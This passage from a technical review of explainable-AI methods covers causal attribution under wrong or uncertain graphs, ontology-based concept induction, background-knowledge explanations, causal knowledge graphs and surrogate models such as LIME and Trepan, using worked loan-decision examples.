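### Why data leave several graphs possible

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the graph from data with the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, or that become independent once the values of some other variables are known. Finally, it uses colliders to work out the direction of some of the remaining links.

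Suppose the algorithm receives plenty of records from the earlier lending example, where the true graph is gift → balance ← salary → repayment. It should find the three links. Gifts and salaries are unrelated until the balance is known, so balance must be a collider, with both arrows pointing into it. But the records can't determine the direction of the link between salary and repayment, because both versions of the graph imply the same independences. A loan officer knows that the salary comes first.

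If nobody records gifts, the data alone also can't establish whether salary affects balance or balance affects salary. Some algorithms, such as DirectLiNGAM, recover directions by making stronger assumptions about the data.

### One reversed arrow

Suppose salaries have a standard deviation of $10,000 and gifts one of $3,000, both normally distributed (a negative gift is money sent to relatives). As before, people save 30% of their salary. Two analysts have records of salaries and balances only. One draws salary → balance and estimates that each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to the balance. The other draws balance → salary and estimates that each extra dollar of balance adds

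$$\frac{0.3\times 10{,}000^2}{0.3^2\times 10{,}000^2+3{,}000^2}=\frac{5}{3}\approx 1.67$$

dollars to the salary. Both models fit the records equally well.

The refused applicant's salary is $5,000 below average and the balance is $3,000 below, which puts the bank's total $20,000 below average. If balance causes salary, the $3,000 shortfall in the balance predicts the applicant's full $5,000 shortfall in salary, so salary itself explains none of the shortfall in the total.

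| Score | Salary → balance: salary, balance | Balance → salary: salary, balance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −$5,000, −$15,000 | −$5,000, −$15,000 |
| Causal | −$8,750, −$11,250 | −$2,500, −$17,500 |
| Asymmetric | −$12,500, −$7,500 | $0, −$20,000 |

The bank's formula and records are the same in both columns. Causal integrated gradients give the same scores as the asymmetric row, so they also go from giving the salary most of the credit to giving it none.

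The second analyst would also give bad advice. According to that graph, paying $3,750 into the account would raise the applicant's salary by $6,250 and bring the total to $225,000. In reality, the salary would stay the same, the total would reach $218,750, and the bank would refuse again.

### Removing, reversing and adding links

Michiels and colleagues tested causal integrated gradients on damaged graphs. They removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the true links, reversed the same proportions, or added false links without creating cycles. In one test, they repeated the search for the genes that drive development in their simulated cells. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The method scored 97.8 with the correct graph. The table gives average scores over five runs with damage to the network of driving genes.

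| Damage | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Damage among the background genes, which play no part in development, made almost no difference. All nine of those scores were between 96 and 98.

The other test repeated the earlier comparison with true causal effects, but only for root inputs. The researchers tested removal by deleting links from the true equations. For reversed and added links, they had to fit new equations because the true ones would not have reflected the change. Again, removing or reversing links did substantial damage, and adding false links did very little.

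They hypothesize that a false link has no real signal behind it, so its fitted weight shrinks towards zero. This is not quite right, because a false cause can still be correlated with its supposed effect. Suppose age affects balances only through salaries, and an analyst adds an arrow from age to balance. Older people do have higher balances, but among people with the same salary, age makes no difference. An equation that includes both salary and age will therefore give age a weight near zero. If the arrow from salary were missing, age would take on part of salary's weight. False links are harmless here because the true causes are still in the equation.

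This also helps to explain why reversal is so damaging. Removing a quarter of the links eliminates as many true links as reversing a quarter, but removal caused a drop of only 4 points and reversal a drop of 19, so most of the damage from reversal must come from the backward links. A gene's activity helps to predict its regulator's activity, so the fitted weight on a backward link stays large and credit flows in the wrong direction.

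The same tolerance should extend to other methods that use a link only through its estimated strength, such as causal Shapley values with fitted equations. It doesn't extend to asymmetric Shapley values or DAG-SHAP, where even a weak arrow restricts the permitted orders. An analyst who adds doubtful arrows as a precaution therefore needs to know which kind of method will use them.

The tests corrupted links at random, which is easier to handle than the errors that occur in practice. Errors in a database may cluster around little-studied genes, and an expert may get a whole sequence of events backwards.

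### Scores weighted by a learned graph

Causal SHAP learns its graph from data and also weights the scores by estimated effects. The PC algorithm usually leaves some links undirected, so Ng and colleagues use a second algorithm, IDA, to estimate the strength of each link in the graphs that remain possible, and average the estimates. They multiply the strengths along each path from an input to the real outcome, then add the products to get the input's total effect, $W_i$. In one of their simulations, a unit of diet score adds 0.4 to body mass index, and a unit of body mass index adds 1.5 to cardiovascular risk, so the total effect of diet is 0.6.

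If $\psi_i$ is the input's causal Shapley value, the final score is

$$\phi_i=\gamma_i\,\psi_i\;\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{\sum_j \gamma_j\,\psi_j},\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ is the input's share of the total effects, and the fraction rescales the scores so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

In another simulation, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35 and stress 0.26, very close to the reference scores of 5.22 and 0.25. It gave coffee 0, while Kernel SHAP, a standard version, gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP was also the closest of six methods on the cardiovascular data, but it was less accurate there, giving sleep 2.24 against a reference of 3.64.

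The reference scores came from applying SHAP to a set of inputs that left out coffee, which is a strange standard for a model that receives it. Ng and colleagues prove that Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to any input without a path to the outcome in the graph, however heavily the model relies on it. In the premium card example, salary affects repayment but the card does not, so Causal SHAP would give salary all the credit even if the bank looked only at the card.

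The rescaling can also reverse the sign of an input's score. Suppose a prediction is 0.1 above average because one input adds 0.5 and another subtracts 0.4, and their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted scores are 0.20 and −0.24, which add up to −0.04. To make them add up to 0.1, the method multiplies both by −2.5, giving −0.5 and +0.6. The input that raised the prediction now appears to have lowered it. Ng and colleagues prove that, before rescaling, an input's score can't fall when its contributions stay the same or grow. They say this remains true after rescaling, but it doesn't, because if the second input had no influence, the first would score +0.5 instead of −0.5 with the same contributions.

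The correct graph was unknown for the real data, so the researchers added inputs in each method's order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP had the best average score for separating patients from controls on both datasets, irritable bowel syndrome (0.8594) and colorectal cancer (0.6271). The runners-up scored 0.8589 and 0.6263, and results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these leads are weak evidence that Causal SHAP is better. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive inputs highly, whether or not they cause the disease.

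A score from this method combines what the model does with what the learned graph implies about the outcome, and the reader can't separate the two. A missed link is particularly serious because it may remove an input's only path to the outcome and reduce that input's score to zero. Missed links are likely in the irritable bowel syndrome example, which has 31 inputs and only 294 people in the training data.

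### Too many arrows or too few

Rahman and colleagues prove some results about wrong graphs in root-cause analysis, which compares records from before and after a fault to find the variables whose own mechanisms changed. The task is to explain a fault in a system, not a model's prediction. They count a set of variables as a solution if changing only those variables' mechanisms, within the given graph, can reproduce both sets of records. If $G_1$ contains no arrows or hidden common causes that $G_2$ lacks, then

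$$\mathrm{Solutions}(G_1)\subseteq\mathrm{Solutions}(G_2)$$

because a graph with more arrows can reproduce everything that the sparser graph can.

A causal graph with missing arrows can add false causes to an explanation. Suppose wages fall across a region, and balances fall with them. If the graph includes the arrow salary → balance, a change in what determines salaries is enough to explain both declines. Without that arrow, what determines balances also seems to have changed.

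A false arrow in a causal graph can hide a real cause. Suppose wages fall and relatives independently stop giving money. If the graph has a false arrow from salary to gifts, a program might attribute the missing gifts to low wages. Earlier records would contradict this if they included people on similarly low wages who received gifts. But if wages have fallen below any in the records, there is no such evidence, and the program can attribute the missing gifts to wages alone.

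The proofs assume that the true graph has a single smallest solution and that the wrong graph can still reproduce the data. Under these assumptions, every smallest solution on a sparser graph includes all the true causes, and at least one smallest solution on a denser graph contains no false causes. The proofs don't cover reversed arrows, which were the most damaging error in the gene experiments.

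Rahman and colleagues also introduced errors into the graphs for 100 simulated systems with hidden common causes. With the true graph, their method found exactly the right set of causes in 84% to 88% of the systems. The figure was 84% when they added 50% false links and 87% when they deleted half of the hidden common causes from the graph, but it fell to 76% when they also deleted half of the causal arrows.

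### Causes that nobody recorded

A graph can have every arrow between the recorded variables right and still mislead if an unrecorded variable affects two of them. Suppose half of all applicants come from wealthy families. These applicants earn $100,000, while the rest earn $60,000, and their families also add $20,000 to their balances. If employers then stop favouring wealthy families, so that half of each group gets the better-paid jobs, the average family contribution among people earning $100,000 falls from $20,000 to $10,000. The relation between salary and balance has changed, although people still build up their balances in the same way. An analyst who knows nothing about the families would conclude that people's saving habits had changed.

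Rahman and colleagues show that data can sometimes settle such cases. Suppose 80% of applicants had both a high salary and a high balance before the change, and 70% have a high salary and a low balance after it. If balances still responded to salaries in the same way, at least 80% of people would have a high balance when their salary is high, and at least 70% would have a low one. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the mechanism behind balances must have changed, whatever the hidden causes are. This assumes that the hidden causes are distributed as before.

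They tested their method on a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known. When the variable that caused the fault was recorded, a competing method was right in all 52 cases and theirs in 88%. When they hid that variable and the methods had to find the variables it directly affects, theirs was right in about 85% of cases and the best competitor in 73%.

Michiels and colleagues warn that causal integrated gradients counts the effect of a hidden common cause in an input's direct term. To measure the error, they deleted one of an input's two causes and compared the indirect credit from the fitted equations with the credit from the true ones. The typical error was 29% with both causes present and 74% to 79% with one missing. Some of this error is unavoidable because a cause outside the graph can't receive any credit.

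Hidden causes can also make advice fail. The refused applicant needed a $10,000 pay rise if people save 30% of their salary. Suppose they save only 20%, and family wealth accounts for the rest of the correlation between salary and balance. The pay rise would then add only $2,000 to the balance, leaving the total at $220,000, too low for approval.

### Advice without the true equations

Even a correct graph does not guarantee that advice will work. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* proves that if an action affects other inputs, a guarantee generally requires the true equations, which no amount of data can establish, even from experiments. Suppose half of low earners and half of high earners have savings. Pay might have no effect on saving, or a pay rise might make every saver start spending and every spender start saving. If employers handed out pay rises at random, half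 of the recipients would have savings in either case. But an applicant who has savings now would keep them in the first case and lose them in the second.

The paper offers two ways to give advice that will probably work. One averages over many possible equations, assuming only that the noise is normally distributed and added to the effect of the causes. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on every input that the action can't affect. In both cases the advice has to satisfy

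$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_a)]\;\geq\;0.5+\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}[h(x_a)]$$

where $h$ is the model's estimated probability of a good outcome and $x_a$ is the uncertain record after action $a$. A larger $\gamma$ demands a wider safety margin.

In a test on a simulated loan dataset with seven variables and a known graph, advice based on fitted linear equations worked 19% of the time when the lender used logistic regression. Averaging over equations raised this to 100%, for 14% more effort than the best advice based on the true equations. The group-based method worked 94% of the time and took 50% more effort. The linear equations failed so often partly because the advice that takes the least effort stops exactly at the lender's threshold, where even a small overestimate leaves the applicant short. When the lender used a random forest, advice based on fitted linear equations worked 94% of the time.

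These methods assume a correct graph and no hidden common causes. If part of the graph is missing or confounded, the paper recommends considering only actions whose effects can still be identified from the data.

### Working with several possible graphs

An analyst who can't draw every arrow may still know the causal order of the variables. For methods that fit equations, the analyst can then draw an arrow from every earlier variable to every later one. This graph includes all the true arrows, and with enough data the false ones should get weights near zero. Rahman and colleagues went further in tests on a replica of an online shop. They assumed that every recorded service affected the one under examination and that all of them shared a hidden cause. Their method ranked the faulty service first in 88% of cases, against 75% for the best competitor, even though two of the competitors had the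 true graph. On a second shop the figures were 78% and 71%, a gap that could be due to chance.

An ordering doesn't help when its direction is in doubt. Ng and colleagues propose, as future work, combining several possible graphs. But averaging scores across graphs can mislead. For the refused applicant, averaging the asymmetric scores over the two directions gives −$6,250 for salary and −$13,750 for balance, which is wrong on either graph.

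Advice is safer when the recommended action works on all the candidate graphs. Paying $5,000 into the account would get this applicant the loan whichever way the arrow between salary and balance points, but a $10,000 pay rise would do so only if salary affects balance.

The analyst can publish attribution scores for each plausible graph. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions that are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied", and they want researchers to report those assumptions alongside the scores. The refused applicant's low balance counts against them on both graphs and with all three kinds of score. The claim that the low salary did more harm than the low balance holds only for asymmetric scores, and only if salary affects balance.

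## How do ontologies and knowledge graphs enter an explanation?

A loan officer who can't draw a causal graph may still know that fruit picking is seasonal work, or that nobody's lowest balance of the year is above their average balance. Facts like these can supply the terms for an explanation or exclude impossible applicants from it, but they don't predict the effects of an intervention. Some researchers also store causal effects in knowledge graphs.

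### Describing what a model responds to

Suppose a lender refuses a ski instructor and a fruit picker but approves a nurse and a teacher. Concept induction searches an ontology for a class that includes the first two people and excludes the others. If $P$ is the set of refused applicants, $N$ the set of approved ones, and $K$ the ontology together with the known facts about each applicant, a perfect description $E$ satisfies

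$$K\models E(p)\ \text{ for all } p\in P,\qquad K\not\models E(n)\ \text{ for all } n\in N$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies". DL-Learner, the program used in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), builds candidate descriptions by refining earlier ones and scores each on how well it separates the two groups.

"Seasonal worker" and "outdoor worker" would both be perfect descriptions here, and the four decisions aren't enough to determine which is right. Another query might be enough, such as an application from a shop assistant hired for the Christmas rush, who works seasonally but indoors.

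*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used concept induction to label individual units inside a neural network, which requires access to the network's internals. The network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and the researchers examined the 64 units of a layer near its output. For each unit, the positive examples were photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its highest value, and the negative examples were those that activated it to at most 20%. Each photograph came with a list of the objects in it, and the researchers matched these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The network never received the lists or the hierarchy.

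One unit had a highest activation of 10.90, so its positive examples were the photographs that produced at least 8.72. The best description was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994, meaning that it classified 99.4% of the examples correctly. To test this label, the researchers searched Google Images for new photographs of crosswalks. Of the 186 they used, 165 activated the unit to at least 8.72. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its new photographs reached the unit's threshold, and 20 labels passed. The table shows six of the labels they tested.

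| Label | Coverage | New photographs of the label that activate the unit | Photographs of other labels that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| road | 0.984 | 100% | 73.9% |
| central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

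The two labels that failed had the highest coverage, possibly because few photographs activate a unit strongly. With 10 positive examples and 990 negative ones, a class that contains none of them correctly excludes every negative and has a coverage of 0.99. Hardly any photographs show both a plank and a casserole, so that label could score well without describing the unit.

The test on new photographs is much more informative, but a unit can pass it without being selective. The "central reservation" unit passed even though it also responded to 85% of the other photographs. Dalal and colleagues compare the two groups of photographs in a separate statistical test and describe both 80% thresholds as ad hoc. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) keeps the 80% requirement for confirming labels. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics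 in Audio Classification* (2026) counts a unit as active at 60% of its highest value.

Even the crosswalk label may not be quite right. Some of the photographs that strongly activated the unit contained no crosswalk, so it may respond to painted stripes or to something else common in city streets. Although the ontology has two million classes, the search can only return those that somebody has linked to the photographs. If a unit responds to long shadows and nobody listed shadows among the objects, the search will return the closest class it can find. And if the list of objects for a photograph omits a visible crosswalk, $K$ does not imply that the photograph shows one, so the calculation treats it as having none.

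Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared labels from concept induction with labels from GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text. They report an advantage for concept induction. They also argue that people can follow how it chooses a label, whereas a language model that labels units is another black box. This makes errors easier to trace, but it doesn't make them less likely.

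### Rules about a model's outputs

Concept induction can also be used on a model's outputs, which requires only querying the model. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* considers a classifier that labels pictures of giraffes and zebras "zoo". If an ontology lists both as wild animals, the explanation can be shortened to a rule that the classifier labels pictures of wild animals "zoo". The paper calls such shorter explanations semantically identical to the longer ones, but this is true only if the pictures show no other wild animals. The two rules give different predictions for a picture of a wolf, and finding out which is right requires querying the classifier with one.

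The same paper argues that this approach moves the likely sources of error from the explanation algorithm to the data and the knowledge, where people can control them more easily. This argument is reasonable for a small ontology that a specialist has checked, but less so for one with two million classes.

*Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) explains a neural network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria. One description learned from the network's predictions was "has a ring of size five". To explain the prediction for one molecule, the method adds a justification, a minimal set of facts that implies the description. Here, the facts are that the molecule contains a certain structure, that the structure is a hetero-aromatic ring of size five, and that every such ring is a ring of size five.

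The last fact is true of chemistry but gives no information about the network, which may respond only to hetero-aromatic rings or to a single atom in them. The same description can also have several justifications. Himmelhuber and colleagues choose the shortest and leave open which would explain the prediction best.

Himmelhuber and colleagues check their explanations against the network indirectly, using GNNExplainer, a program that marks the atoms and bonds that most influence a prediction. Their fidelity measure is the share of the parts required by the explanation that GNNExplainer also marks. If the explanation mentions a methyl group, which has three carbon-hydrogen bonds, and GNNExplainer marks two of them, the score is two thirds. This is different from comparing the outputs of a surrogate and a black box. As they acknowledge, the measure assumes that GNNExplainer is right about the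 network. An explanation therefore gets a perfect score even when both programs make the same mistake.

### Inventing realistic neighbours

Many local explanations depend on invented records that resemble the one under study. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes Doctor XAI, which uses a medical ontology to alter a patient's history and generate similar patients. Doctor XAI then explains the model's prediction from how the model behaves on these generated patients. In principle, the method works for any sequential data with an ontology.

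Suppose an ontology lists type 1 and type 2 diabetes under "diabetes" and a broken wrist under "injury", and puts both categories under "medical condition". Type 1 diabetes is then two links from type 2 and four from a broken wrist. A program that prefers short distances will replace type 1 diabetes with type 2 before it tries a broken wrist, so the altered history is more likely to resemble a real patient's.

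The distances reflect how doctors classify diseases, and a model may group them differently. High blood pressure and kidney failure affect different organ systems but often occur together, so a model might treat either as a sign of the same risk. A program that only swaps diagnoses that are close in the doctors' classification won't test whether the model does this.

Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, investigated whether more realistic neighbours lead to better explanations. They used LORE, which generates records similar to the original (its neighbours), queries the model about them, fits a decision tree to the answers and extracts rules from the tree. One of their black boxes was a random forest that sorts three-hour stretches of fishing voyages into six types, such as trawling and anchoring, with 98% accuracy. Its nine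 inputs include a vessel's lowest and median speeds. Altering these separately could produce a vessel with a lowest speed of 12 knots and a median of 3, so they required the speed statistics to stay in ascending order. They also made the program more likely to alter the inputs that distinguish the vessel's type of movement from the others.

They compared this generator with others, including one that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from a description of the constraints. The first two columns of numbers give averages over repeated runs, and the last two describe the trees for one trawling vessel.

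| Generator | Distance from the original record | Difference from the training data | Leaves in the tree | Inputs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 119.1 | 111.9 | 153 | 9 |
| LORE's usual method | 6.0 | 12.9 | 39 | 9 |
| With constraints | 2.2 | 13.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Written by Gemini | 11.9 | 8.1 | 5 | 3 |

The constraints brought the invented vessels closer to the original. They made the vessels no more realistic than LORE's usual method did by this measure of difference, although a second measure favoured the constraints. Both measures compare the invented vessels with the whole training set, which is awkward because a program that stays close to one trawler should produce records unlike those of the whole fleet.

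The smaller trees are easier to read, but they are small partly because they have few cases to separate. The constrained generator produced only a few of the six types of movement near the original vessel, and a tree with three leaves can predict at most three types.

The other black box predicted infection levels in Spanish provinces from COVID-19 and population mobility levels in previous weeks. The constrained generator used probabilities estimated from the training data to avoid sudden jumps in either level. The random generator's data were closest to the training data by both measures of difference, which Cappuccio and colleagues attribute partly to the limited number of values the inputs can take. The published rules also don't match the published trees. The tree for the constrained generator supposedly has two leaves and uses one input, but the rule printed for it has eight conditions.

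Cappuccio and colleagues expected better neighbours to produce more meaningful rules, but report that they did not. One rule predicted the second-highest infection level if the level two weeks earlier was not the second-highest and the level six weeks earlier was not the highest. They attribute this to methods such as LORE, which look for the fewest conditions that separate the predictions and ignore how the inputs depend on each other.

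That may be right, but a rule that makes no sense to an epidemiologist could still describe the random forest accurately. The researchers judged the rules on structure, complexity and interpretability, which can't distinguish a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a strange model.

### Shorter reasons from background rules

Logical methods can guarantee that an explanation is true of the model, provided that someone can translate the whole model into logic. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of inputs $S$ whose values guarantee the prediction, and which no longer does so if any input is removed. For a record $v$ with prediction $c$, the guarantee is

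$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{i\in S}(x_i=v_i)\ \rightarrow\ f(x)=c$$

This covers every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones, and so may require a long list. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, add background knowledge $\varphi$, a set of rules that real records obey:

$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{i\in S}(x_i=v_i)\,\wedge\,\varphi(x)\ \rightarrow\ f(x)=c$$

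One of their examples is a small model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000:

1. If the person is married, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict no.
3. Otherwise, predict yes.

For a separated man whose relationship is recorded as "not in family", the model predicts "no" at step 2. Without background knowledge, the sufficient reason needs all three inputs. If we leave out his marital status, he might be married, and step 1 would apply. If we leave out his sex or his relationship, step 3 might apply. If we add the rule that every man recorded as "not in family" is separated, his sex and relationship imply that he isn't married, so those two inputs are sufficient.

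Background rules have the opposite effect on counterfactuals, which may then have to change more features. Without the rule, changing the man's status to "married" is enough to change the prediction. The rule excludes this change because he would be a married man who is not in a family. Yu and colleagues conclude that his status and relationship must change together. Their conclusion also requires a rule that husbands are married, because otherwise the program could change only his relationship and make him a separated husband.

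They tested the method on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, using rules that a program found in the training data. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for three models trained on a lending dataset.

| Model | Sufficient reason, without and with rules | Change needed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 5.30, 4.30 | 1.00, 1.41 |
| Boosted trees | 1.99, 1.80 | 1.00, 2.04 |
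| Binarised neural network | 4.36, 2.49 | 1.35, 1.90 |

Changing one input was always enough to flip the boosted trees' predictions when impossible applicants were allowed, but it took two changes on average when the rules excluded them.

The guarantee is now only as reliable as the rules. The program found nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, all true of the training data, and their average accuracy on new data was above 98%. However, Yu and colleagues count a rule as correct for every record that doesn't violate it, including records to which it doesn't apply. If a rule applies to 20 people out of 1,000 and is wrong about 10 of them, its accuracy is still 99%. The guarantee also doesn't cover an unusual applicant who violates one of the rules, and unusual applicants may be the ones who most need an explanation.

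Adding true rules about the world can also make an explanation include inputs that the model ignores. The bank in the earlier example lends to anyone with a premium card and ignores salaries, so the only minimal sufficient reason for an approval is the card. But if we add the rule that everyone who earns more than $90,000 has a premium card, a salary above that becomes a sufficient reason too.

Yu and colleagues give an even stranger case, adapted here to lending. A bank approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria, and one applicant meets the first two but not the third. Suppose a background rule guarantees that everyone who fails the third criterion meets the other two. Failing the third criterion is then a sufficient reason for approval, even though failing a criterion can only hurt an applicant in this model.

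Their program offers some protection because it can list the rules an explanation depends on. For the explanation that mentions the salary, it would list the rule about who has a card, and for the one that mentions the card, it would list no rules. A reader who sees that rule can tell that the salary may have come from the background knowledge rather than the model.

The rules also affect how other explanation methods are judged. Yu and colleagues checked whether the inputs chosen by SHAP were enough to guarantee the prediction. On most datasets, about 40% of its explanations passed without background rules and about 80% with them. SHAP's explanations were the same in both tests, so more passed only because the rules excluded some of the counterexamples.

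### Causal effects in a knowledge graph

An ordinary knowledge graph can record that distraction causes collisions, but a single link doesn't show how strong the effect is or how it comes about. In *CausalKG*, Jaimini and Sheth (2022) propose adding this information. They start with a causal graph and data, and extend the domain's ontology with the concepts of treatment, mediator and outcome. They then estimate the effects of one variable on another and attach the estimates to the links. Their format, RDF*, lets one statement be the subject of another, so an estimate can be attached to "distraction causes collisions".

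In CausalKG's driving example, a distracted driver may hit another car directly or by suddenly changing lanes. CausalKG would store the direct effect of distraction, its indirect effect through lane changes, and the total effect.

The knowledge graph also links these variables to related ones, such as phone use, rain and snow. Jaimini and Sheth argue that these links can suggest possible causes that someone using only the causal graph would miss. The knowledge graph can't correct the causal graph, so a reversed arrow would lead to wrong effects here too.

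The aim is to answer questions such as whether phone use or a slippery road caused a particular collision. The stored effects are averages, so answering such a question requires further assumptions about that collision.

CausalKG is meant to explain the domain, not how a model works. Jaimini and Sheth draw this distinction themselves, and they associate explaining a model with tools such as SHAP and LIME. Suppose a self-driving car brakes near a pedestrian because its model has learned to brake at a certain kind of kerb. The knowledge graph would still connect braking with the danger to the pedestrian, which is a good reason to brake but not the reason the car braked.

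### When a language model adds the knowledge

Language models can turn facts from a knowledge graph into fluent explanations, which makes it easy to mix facts about the domain with facts about the black-box model. In Cappuccio and colleagues' experiments, the language models wrote only the programs that invent neighbours. The researchers judged these programs on the data they produced, such as how closely the invented vessels resembled real ones. As future work, they suggest that a language model could take a rule from LORE or a score from SHAP and add context, constraints or causal relationships learned from an expert. Their results therefore don't show whether such explanations would be true of the black-box model or whether readers would like them.

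Whether an explanation is convincing and whether it is true need separate tests. Suppose a language model receives an attribution that credits a loan approval entirely to the applicant's premium card, along with a knowledge graph in which the bank issues that card to high earners. The model might write that the bank approved the loan because the applicant has a high income. A loan officer would probably find this more convincing than an explanation that mentions only the card. To find out whether it is true, someone would have to submit an application with a low salary and the card. The bank would approve it, which would show that the approval did not depend on a high income.

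## How is expert knowledge built into a surrogate model?

One extra application was enough to test the claim that the bank approved a loan because of a high income. A surrogate takes more checking because it is a model in its own right, with a prediction for every applicant it covers. Methods for building surrogates differ in their details, but most of them try to solve some version of this problem:

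$$g^{*}=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;L(f,g,\pi)+\Omega(g)+\lambda K(g)$$

$f$ is the black box and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$, such as small decision trees. $L$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree, and $\pi$ determines how much each input counts. $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity, for example the number of leaves in a tree. $K(g)$ measures how much $g$ conflicts with expert knowledge, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues use the first two terms in LIME, and the third follows the general scheme of Jeyasothy and colleagues.

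Experts can also impose a hard constraint, which removes from $G$ every surrogate that breaks a rule. In the earlier postcode example, a hard constraint would have kept the postcode out of the surrogate, however much this reduced its fidelity.

### A linear surrogate for one case

LIME fits a linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. To explain the classification of a text $x$, it deletes words at random, records the black box's output for each altered text $z$, and minimises

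$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The complexity term is a strict limit on the number of words in the explanation. With 5,000 altered cases, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took a laptop less than three seconds. An image classifier took about ten minutes.

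The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. The Old Boys' Club Bank lends only to men with good credit, and it refused Alice, a woman with bad credit. Suppose LIME queries the bank about Alice, a man with bad credit, a woman with good credit and a man with good credit. Only the last gets a loan. If Alice has a weight of 1 and each applicant with one difference has a weight of $w$, the formula gives the man with good credit a weight of $w^2$. The best linear fit then adds the same amount for being a man as for having good credit:

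$$\frac{w}{1+w}$$

With $w=1$, which treats all four applicants equally, each change is worth 0.5. With $w=0.25$, each is worth 0.2, and both values approach zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. The widest neighbourhood makes it look as if good credit would take Alice halfway to a loan, although the bank refuses every woman. A very narrow one correctly shows that neither change would help by itself, but doesn't show that the two together would.

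An additive surrogate sums a separate function of each input, so the contribution of good credit can't depend on gender. LIME's linear model is the simplest example. Anyone who chooses an additive form in advance claims that the inputs act separately. This is true of the bank that adds the salary to five times the balance, and a linear surrogate fitted to that bank's totals would recover the formula exactly.

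Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered cases and showing it to the reader. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured this fit for neural networks trained on eight datasets. A fit score of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces all the variation in the network's output near a case, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant.

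The linear surrogates' average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.89. Ordinary decision trees did better on six of the eight datasets, with 0.89 against 0.30 on Californian house prices. On Ames house prices, however, the trees scored 0.51 and the linear surrogates 0.87. The linear explanations hardly changed when the program drew new random cases, even on the datasets where they fitted worst, so getting the same explanation twice is weak evidence that it fits.

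Experts can add knowledge to a linear surrogate by stating in advance what weights they expect. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list BayLIME, a version of LIME that does this, and warn that incorrect expectations may bias it. In Bayesian linear regression, the resulting weight is a compromise between the expected weight and the weight estimated from the data. If credit experts expect a weight of zero for postcodes, the estimate from the queries is 0.4, and both count equally, the weight in the explanation is 0.2. More queries would move it towards 0.4. An expectation is therefore safer than a hard constraint when it is easy to run many queries, because enough evidence can override it.

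### Growing a tree from queries

A surrogate can also cover all of a model's inputs at once. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan, an algorithm that approximates a whole neural network with one decision tree. Trepan only needs to query the network, so it also works for other black-box models.

Programs that learn a decision tree from data have fewer examples at each node as the tree grows. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets has 303 heart patients, so after four even splits only about 19 remain at each node. Trepan avoids this shortage by generating artificial patient records that satisfy all the earlier splits on the path to a node. It labels them with the network's predictions and continues until the node has at least 1,000 examples, real and artificial combined.

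It then looks for the split that best separates the network's answers. A common measure is information gain:

$$IG(X_i,S)=H(S)-\sum_j\frac{|S_j|}{|S|}H(S_j),\qquad H(S)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

$S$ is the set of examples at the node, $S_j$ is the subset in which input $X_i$ has value $j$, and $p_c$ is the share of examples with answer $c$. If the answers are half "yes" and half "no", $H$ is 1 bit, and a split that separates them perfectly has a gain of 1 bit. Craven and Shavlik use a variant called the gain ratio.

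Trepan always expands the node with the most room for improvement, which it scores as

$$\mathrm{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\mathrm{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

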